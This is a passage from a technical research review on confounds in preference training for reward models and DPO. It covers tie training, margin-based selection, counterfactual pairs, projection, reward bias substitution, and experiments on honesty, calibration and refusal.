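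The language-model test used the invented hotels, where a small Llama model had learned to rely on irrelevant details such as the size of the lobby. Moya and colleagues added ties, which are pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality, until ties made up 30% of the training data. In the high-contrast version, one hotel had the best possible irrelevant details and the other had the worst. In the low-contrast version, the details followed quality, so the two hotels' details barely differed. The columns show accuracy when the details match quality, when they are unrelated to it and when they are reversed.

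| Training data | Match | Unrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so the amount of training can't explain why the high-contrast ties led to better scores on reversed details. Training probably left some reliance on the details, since a model that ignored them should score about the same in every column.

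A modest number of ties produced much of the improvement. In runs with five random seeds, accuracy on reversed details rose by 11.4 percentage points when ties made up a tenth of the data, and by 22.3 points when they made up half.

Ties also helped the neural network that had to extract the value and the confounds from a nonlinear mixture. When ties made up a quarter of its data, the gap between its accuracy on congruent pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs fell from about 70 percentage points to 45. Ties made little visible difference with small datasets, because sampling error was the larger problem. All of these tests used artificial data with known confounds, and none measured honesty, calibration or refusal.

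### Choosing ties by margin

Selecting ordinary pairs with large margins can strengthen a confound, but selecting ties with large margins weakens it. On a tie the whole margin comes from the confound, so a large margin shows that the model relies on it heavily there. *Selective Tie Learning* turns this into a rule:

1. Train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs.
2. Use it to compute the implicit margin of every candidate tie.
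3. Keep the ties with the largest absolute margins, and train a new model on these and the ordinary pairs.

The expected benefit of adding one tie is proportional to

$$m \tanh(m/2)$$

A tie with a margin of 2 is worth about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5, and a tie with no margin is worth nothing because the model already scores both options equally.

This formula follows directly from the tie's gradient when there is only one confound. When there are several, a tie with a large margin can still increase the model's overall reliance on them. The paper proves that choosing the ties with the largest margins is best on average among rules that use only margins. The proof assumes that the confound differences in the candidate ties are normally distributed, with the same pattern of variances and correlations as in the ordinary pairs. It also treats each tie separately, although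 two similar ties partly duplicate each other's effect.

The researchers tested the rule on two tasks, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a pool of 2,000 ties. The first task was a new version of the hotel comparison. The second used pairs of a safe and an unsafe response, with the safe one always preferred. The researchers inserted blue diamond emojis into both responses, usually more into the safe one, and made each tie by pairing the safe response with a copy that had every diamond removed.

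| Task and test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, confound reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Hotels, confound unrelated to quality | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Emojis, confound reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Emojis, confound unrelated to safety | 77.5% | 81.3% |

A model that had learned to avoid diamonds would do well when the pattern reversed but would gain nothing when the diamonds were uninformative. The improvement on the tests with an unrelated confound therefore suggests that the rule reduced reliance on the confound.

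On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. A more compute-intensive rule, which estimates each tie's effect from gradients and the curvature of the loss, did about as well on hotels and slightly worse on emojis. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 500 selected ties gave 62.6% accuracy on reversed hotels, versus 27.2% for random ties.

Removing a useful shortcut can lower accuracy on data like the training data. On the emoji task, it fell from 96.1% without ties to 92.6% with the full pool, but on hotels it hardly changed.

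Restarting from the original model also mattered. When the researchers continued training the model that had already learned the confound, its accuracy on reversed data rose, but its average margin on held-out ties grew. The higher accuracy therefore did not show that the model had stopped using the confound.

The ties in these experiments were equal by construction. If people had instead judged which pairs were tied, some of the largest margins might have come from real differences in the value that they missed. Selecting by margin would then favour false ties, and the coin toss would reduce the weight on the value.

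### Other remedies and what they require

Other remedies differ in what a developer must know about the confound.

| Remedy | Must the developer name the confound? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Capping the difference within pairs | Yes | Measuring the confound in every response |
| Counterfactual pairs | Yes | Rewriting a response to contain more of the confound |
| Projection | Yes | Finding the confound's direction in the model's activations |
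| Neutral pairs from other prompts | No | A confound that does not depend on the prompt |
| Ties | Only to construct them deliberately | Knowing that two responses are equal in the value |

A remedy aimed at one named confound can also shift the model's reliance to a correlated one.

The simplest remedy for length bias is to drop pairs whose responses differ by more than some number of words. This makes the model learn the bias more slowly, but training still approaches the same weight on length if raters favour longer responses by the same amount per word in the remaining pairs.

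A cap can do harm when combined with a contaminated margin filter. In the filtering example, suppose a developer first capped the confound difference so that its standard deviation fell from 3 to about 0.3. Early in training, the confound would have only about a tenth of the value's weight, and accuracy on new, uncapped pairs would be around 90%. At the equilibrium, the confound would have about 0.92 times the value's weight, and accuracy would be about 61%, compared with 65% after training without a cap. So the cap helps in this example only if training stops early.

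Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual pairs to the training data for their reward models. They took pairs in which neither response had a certain feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it, keeping the chosen response as the preferred one. The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed.

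The change varied widely between features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user, and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the original models had not favoured either feature more often than people did.

Conflicting pairs are likely to overcorrect. The response with more of the feature always loses, so each pair keeps pushing the feature's weight down after it reaches zero. A tie would stop pushing at that point, but unlike a conflicting pair, it would not reward the intended value.

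In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use responses to other prompts to reduce a confound's weight without having to identify it. If two responses both answer some other question, neither is useful, so they label the pair a tie. A reward model that still prefers one of them must be reacting to something like length or formatting. They also add pairs in which a response to the right prompt is preferred to a response to the wrong one.

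Their reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Training a policy with it instead of the ordinary reward model raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 52.5%. These are large improvements in general chat, but they do not show whether the policy became more honest or better calibrated.

*Selective Tie Learning* points out that the theory of tie training does not cover these neutral pairs, because two responses to unrelated prompts usually differ in more than the confound. The method also can't isolate agreement with the user, which depends on what the user said. For refusal, it could produce wrong labels, because a stock refusal written for one harmful request usually suits another and so should beat an irrelevant recipe instead of tying with it.

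**Projection.** Fein and colleagues changed the trained reward model instead of its data. If $h$ is the model's internal representation of a response and $u$ is a direction of length 1 that tracks the confound, projection replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Projecting out a direction prevents the final layer from using it. This worked for length and hedging but not for sycophancy, perhaps because recognising agreement requires comparing the response with the user's claim. Even where projection works, it may only stop the reward model's score from depending on hedging, which is not enough for calibration.

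### Judging that two responses are equal

The main objection to tie training is that someone has to know when two responses are equal in the intended value, which is hard for honesty. If raters could reliably ignore confidence and agreement when judging honesty, the original labels would have fewer errors.

The two-feature model shows what happens when the judge is biased. Suppose a judge calls two responses equal when $\Delta v + b\,\Delta c = 0$, so that extra confidence makes up for some dishonesty. A tie with $\Delta c = d$ then has $\Delta v = -bd$, and its margin is

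$$(w_c - b\,w_v)\,d$$

Training on such ties pushes the confound's weight towards $b$ times the value's weight instead of towards zero, so the model moves towards the judge's bias. In the filtering example, the ratio of the two weights was 0.63 without ties. A careful judge with $b = 0.1$ could bring this ratio close to 0.1, which gives an accuracy of 91%. A judge with $b = 1$ would bring accuracy down to 60%.

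Ties can't make a model better than the best available judgment, but they can help if the people judging them are less biased than the people or models that labelled the other pairs. A developer might therefore have experts judge a small set of ties, although each expert would still need to know the facts and have some evidence of what the model believes.

Errors unrelated to the confound do less damage. If the value difference within the ties has a standard deviation of 0.3, one tie per pair gives an accuracy of 82% in the filtering example, instead of 85%. If the tied responses differ in the value as much as ordinary pairs do, accuracy is 66%, hardly better than with no ties. Moya and colleagues also found that near-ties worked in simulation when the value difference had a fiftieth of the variance of the confound difference.

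When two responses are nearly equal, labeling the pair by coin toss avoids the bias that could come from training on the expert's choice of the slightly better one. A small bias has the most influence when the real difference is small. If the value difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the confound difference has one of 3, even the careful judge with $b = 0.1$ would pick the response with more of the confound in 75% of pairs.

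### Ties for honesty, calibration and refusal

For honesty, the confound is agreement with the user. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One response agrees, and the other says that the capital is Melbourne. If the model represents Canberra as the answer, the two responses are equally dishonest and the pair is a tie, although only the first agrees with the user. If the model is unsure and leans towards Sydney, the first response is more honest and the pair is not a tie. Because both responses are false, a developer should not also use the chosen one for supervised fine-tuning.

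A safer tie would use two correct replies, one of which begins by praising the user. This could reduce flattery but might not stop the model from giving in when the user is wrong.

For calibration, a direct and a hedged version of the same answer are not a true tie, because which one is better depends on whether the answer is right. In the earlier formula $r = aT + bD + cTD$, labelling them as ties would push $b$ towards zero on wrong answers and $b + c$ towards zero on correct ones, so the reward model would learn to ignore expressed confidence.

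A genuine tie could pair an overstatement of confidence with an equally large understatement. If the model is right 70% of the time on some type of question, stating 60% and stating 80% have the same expected score (0.48) under the squared-error reward. Random labels on such pairs would discourage a general preference for higher confidence without penalising a preference for 70%. But the developer has to measure the model's accuracy first, and again as training changes it. If accuracy is really 60%, stating 60% is better, and random labels reward overconfidence half of the time.

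In a simple tie for refusal, two responses refuse the same harmful request, but only one includes a stock apology. Choosing the preferred response at random would reduce the weight on the apology. But if only the response without the apology gives a reason, it may be more useful, and Kim and Kim's results suggest that training on reasons also reduces false refusals. Treating that pair as a tie would give up this benefit.

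This tie also doesn't reduce the weight of alarming words in the prompt, because both responses refuse. That would take a tie on a request that contains such a word and is equally appropriate to answer or refuse. Such requests are rare, and people disagree about them. Matched harmless prompts are more practical. The question about killing a Python process, for example, has a clear right response, so nobody has to judge a tie.

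## Testing what the model learned

A developer can run the cheapest test before any training, by drawing a few hundred pairs at random and having people who know the subject label each one for the value and the likely confounds. The labellers should not see the original preference, the scorer's margin or whether the filter kept the pair.

### Checking the data before and after selection

One can estimate the confound-to-value ratio by regressing the scorer's margins on the labelled differences $\Delta v$ and $\Delta c$. The fitted coefficients are $w_v$ and $w_c$, and the variances come from the sample. Random errors in the value labels make $w_v$ look too small and the ratio too large. If labellers mistake confidence for honesty, $w_v$ looks too large and the ratio too small, because $w_v$ then includes part of the confound's influence.

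The table uses invented numbers for 400 labelled pairs. The value is honesty, and the confound is a confident tone. Every difference is +1 or −1, and the filter keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest margins.

| Invented sample | All pairs | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and tone both favour the chosen response | 160 | 78 | 82 |
| Only honesty favours the chosen response | 140 | 8 | 132 |
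| Only tone favours the chosen response | 60 | 13 | 47 |
| Both favour the rejected response | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| Chosen response is more honest | 75% | 86% | 71% |
| Average confound difference | 0.10 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| Conflicting pairs | 50% | 21% | 60% |
| DPO's final weight on honesty | 1.12 | 1.94 | 0.89 |
| DPO's final weight on tone | 0.27 | 2.42 | −0.14 |

Suppose the regression gives the scorer a weight of 0.5 on honesty and 1 on tone. In the full sample, the variance of honesty is 0.75 and the variance of tone is 0.99. Multiplying each variance by its squared weight gives 0.188 for honesty and 0.99 for tone, so the ratio of tone to honesty is about 5.3.

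In the pairs this filter keeps, the chosen response is more honest 86% of the time, up from 75%, but the average confound difference has also risen, from 0.10 to 0.82. Chance does not explain that rise, since the average in a random subset of 100 pairs would usually fall between −0.1 and 0.3. A developer who checked only the labels would miss it and approve of the filter.

The last two rows use the exact solution for four kinds of pair. A model trained on all the pairs gives honesty about four times as much weight as tone. A model trained on the kept pairs gives tone more weight, so it prefers the confident response whenever the two conflict. That reversal depends on only 21 conflicting pairs, 13 of which favour tone, a split that could easily be due to chance. It would be worth labelling more of the kept pairs before relying on this result.

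The same checks work for other kinds of selection. For reweighting, one computes the averages with the training weights, and for a curriculum, separately for each stage.

Hand labelling is slow, so it would help to find conflicting pairs automatically. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, slightly altered the inputs of a fully trained image classifier and recorded which predictions changed. Predictions changed far more often for conflicting examples than for congruent ones. Using the detected examples to rebalance the Waterbirds training data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. On preference data, someone would still have to check the pairs the method found, because it might also pick out mislabelled pairs, which a model has to memorise individually too.

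### Accuracy on congruent and conflicting pairs

The simplest test is to measure accuracy separately on congruent and conflicting pairs, because an overall average can hide the difference between them, as it does on Waterbirds. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), classifiers tuned by average accuracy sometimes had worst-group accuracy below 10% on new data.

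If accuracy is higher on congruent pairs than on conflicting pairs, the model probably relies on the confound. If it is higher on conflicting pairs, the model has probably learned to avoid the confound, which is also a fault. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally difficult, which is easiest to ensure by building both from the same responses.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether length and formatting sway reward models. It has three versions of every response: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Comparing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the chosen response has the more elaborate style, and "Hard" accuracy covers the three in which the rejected one does. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the top-ranked model in the original results scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7%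 where the styles matched, and 46.6% on Hard. The Hard score is worse than chance, which the model's 70.1% average doesn't show.

Tests of refusal should also score prompts that a model should refuse separately from prompts that it should answer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweighted preference pairs to improve a reward model's scores on RM-Bench. Easy accuracy fell by 44 percentage points on the safety prompts that should be answered. Lamparth and colleagues report that the reweighting reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. RM-Bench combines both kinds of safety prompt into one of four equally weighted subjects. If the two kinds were equally common, a 44-point drop on one would lower the overall Easy score by only about 5.5 points.

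Another useful test is to change the confound and see whether the behaviour changes. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent on factual questions that needed a web search and mathematics questions that needed a Python interpreter. The factual questions always came with a pair of answer tags. When the researchers added those tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web. The hedging test by Fein and colleagues applies the same idea to calibration.

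The pairs that a filter drops are convenient to use as conflicting test pairs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) did something similar with restaurant reviews. The training set contained only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that did not, and 4,279 counterexamples served as test cases. With preference pairs, someone would first have to check the labels, because a filter also drops mislabelled pairs.

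### Reward bias substitution

Results on test pairs can be misleading because the trained model didn't write the responses in them. Lamparth and colleagues show this happening when a developer corrects one confound and the model moves towards another, which they call reward bias substitution.

They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. A Skywork reward model supplied the score $r$, from which they subtracted a penalty for the number of tokens $n$:

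$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

They ran the training four times at each of three penalties. AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level.

| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
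| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The length penalty made responses shorter, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But the model became more confident and less accurate on open questions, and its confidence became less useful for predicting which answers were right. Reinforcement learning without the penalty caused none of this. The researchers' explanation is that hedges use up tokens and already get lower scores from reward models, so a length penalty further trains the model to drop them. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned correct answers, did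 not change significantly.

Most of the extra overconfidence came from lost accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 95% interval for the last TriviaQA figure runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At $\lambda = 4$, most of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise.

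The experiment used one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the penalised models declined to answer more often, which would also lower accuracy. They also did not directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the shift.

### Classifying the outcome of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They measure two changes in the policies' responses. $\Delta J$ is the change in average true reward, meaning the quality the developer wants. $\Delta_j$ is the change in the average amount of a confound $j$ that the correction did not target.

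| True reward | Other confounds stay the same | Another confound changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty is a case of harmful substitution if one takes TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as a confound.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature was partly informative, as length often is. A developer can find out which by testing the correction at several reduced strengths. If any of them works better than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has removed useful information, and weakening it will not help.

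### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set.

The proof is an example. Each response has a length $y_1$, a level of confidence $y_2$ and an amount of the value $y_3$. The true reward is $y_3$, the reward model's score is $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$, and the correction removes $y_1$. Suppose the features of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlations $\Sigma$. The best policy for a reward with weights $c$ then has average features $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore gives

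$$\Delta_2 = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}$$

The table shows four reference models, with $\beta = 1$.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and value | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
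| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Only the reference model differs between rows. The reward model, correction and test set are the same, so every test score is the same. Confidence falls or stays the same in these examples, but if longer responses were less confident, removing length from the reward would raise confidence, as happened in the GRPO experiment.

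Fixed test sets can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well each model picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 with the results of PPO. However, test accuracy left much of the outcome unexplained.

The proof also requires the test responses to come from a different distribution than the reference model's. If the responses came from the reference model and $\beta$ were known, a tester could reweight them to estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate would be poor if training favoured responses that the reference model rarely produces.

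A second theorem shows that the responses of both policies, added to the test, are enough to identify the outcome. This is close to true by definition, because $\Delta J$ and $\Delta_j$ define the outcomes and the tester can now measure them. It assumes that:

- the rewards and features are bounded;
- no feature duplicates another, and each can vary while the rest stay fixed;
- the tester knows the true reward and has a complete list of the confounds.

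The last assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. The true reward for honesty depends on what the model believes, and a confound missing from the list could make substitution look like success. Averages can also hide a change, since a model's average confidence can stay the same while it becomes more confident when wrong and less confident when right. A test of calibration should therefore include AUROC or the Brier score.

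The second theorem applies directly to filtering and reweighting because it requires only the responses of the two trained policies. Lamparth and colleagues prove the first theorem only for corrections to the reward itself, but they expect it to hold for changes to the data too.

### Published length corrections

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published length corrections on five reward models. The first, post-hoc calibration, fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. The second is the projection method of Fein and colleagues. A small Llama model generated 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, and each reward model was used to select the highest-scoring response with and without each correction.

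After calibration, the average size of the correlation between reward and length across the pooled responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a pooled correlation partly reflects differences between prompts, and a reward model only has to choose between responses to the same prompt, so the table gives the correlations within prompts. It also gives length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected reward model's picks.

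| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Calibration | Projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

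Among responses to the same prompt, calibration left three of the five models with a stronger length preference than before, but now for shorter responses. On school mathematics problems, it instead pushed all four newer models towards longer responses, and the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Projection reduced the correlation for every model on AlpacaEval and improved four of the five win rates.

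Most of these effects on win rate are small, and the researchers used calibration at its default strength for every model. They did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses, so the lower win rates could reflect overcorrection or substitution.

The paper also surveys 30 published works on reducing reward model biases. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the new tests of calibration and projection. Another twelve reported that the trained policy or its selected responses improved, but did not track enough other confounds to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining thirteen did not measure or isolate the effect on a policy. None of the 30 measured how much confidence the policy's responses expressed. The published results cannot show whether the methods removed a bias or moved it, though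 this does not mean that the methods failed.

### A decisive experiment on margin selection

The studies of margin-based filtering have a similar gap, because they did not measure honesty, calibration or false refusals. A test of whether this filtering amplifies a confound would compare it with random subsets and the full dataset, as Qi and colleagues did, and would also measure the intended value.

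It would need at least four kinds of training run:

- **All pairs.** This run shows what the model learns without selection.
- **Random subsets.** Several random draws, each the same size as the filtered set, show the effect of having less data.
- **Largest margins.** The scorer should be one that is known to reward the confound.
- **Large margins with the confound balanced.** These pairs also have large margins, but the average confound difference matches that of the full dataset. This run separates the effect of the confound from the effect of training on easy pairs.

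Every run should have the same number of training steps. Otherwise the full dataset would also bring more training.

In the two-feature model, a contaminated filter does the most harm when an answer key sets the labels, and it leaves the relative weights unchanged when the filter's own scorer sets them. Running the experiment with both kinds of label would test that prediction.

A planted confound would test whether the experiment can detect amplification. The emoji task from *Selective Tie Learning* would suit this test because the same model wrote both responses in each pair, so differences between writers cannot explain the preference. A scorer that rewards the added diamonds could filter these pairs. If a model trained on the filtered pairs did not come to prefer diamonds, the experiment would probably be too weak to detect a natural confound.

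The tests should cover congruent and conflicting pairs, and also the responses that each trained model writes.

| Value | Measures of the value | Confounds to track |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Faithfulness to resampled answers; correct answers abandoned after an objection | Agreement with the user, confident wording, length |
| Calibration | Brier score, AUROC, accuracy | Average stated confidence, hedging phrases, length |
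| Appropriate refusal | Refusal rate on each of the four kinds of prompt | Stock apologies, length |

The experiment should use a different scorer for the results than the one that filtered the pairs, since that one would reward the same confound again. The experiment also needs at least two reference models from different developers, because the first theorem shows that the reference model alone can change the outcome.

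Researchers should repeat each run with different random seeds. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of pair selection in online DPO, reports the mean and variance over several seeds. If results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, five runs per training condition give about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points between two conditions at the usual 5% significance level.

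The result would count as amplification if models trained on the largest-margin pairs did worse on conflicting pairs than models trained on random subsets, and their responses showed more of the confound without a matching gain in the value. A rise in confidence with an equal rise in accuracy would not count. Balancing the confound should remove most of the difference between the models. If it did not, the cause would more likely be something else about large-margin pairs, such as how easy they are.

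The result would count against amplification if the filter clearly raised the average confound difference in the training pairs, but models trained on those pairs still matched the random-subset models on every measure. The intervals would also need to be narrow enough to rule out a difference that matters. If the filter did not raise the average, the experiment would not test the hypothesis.
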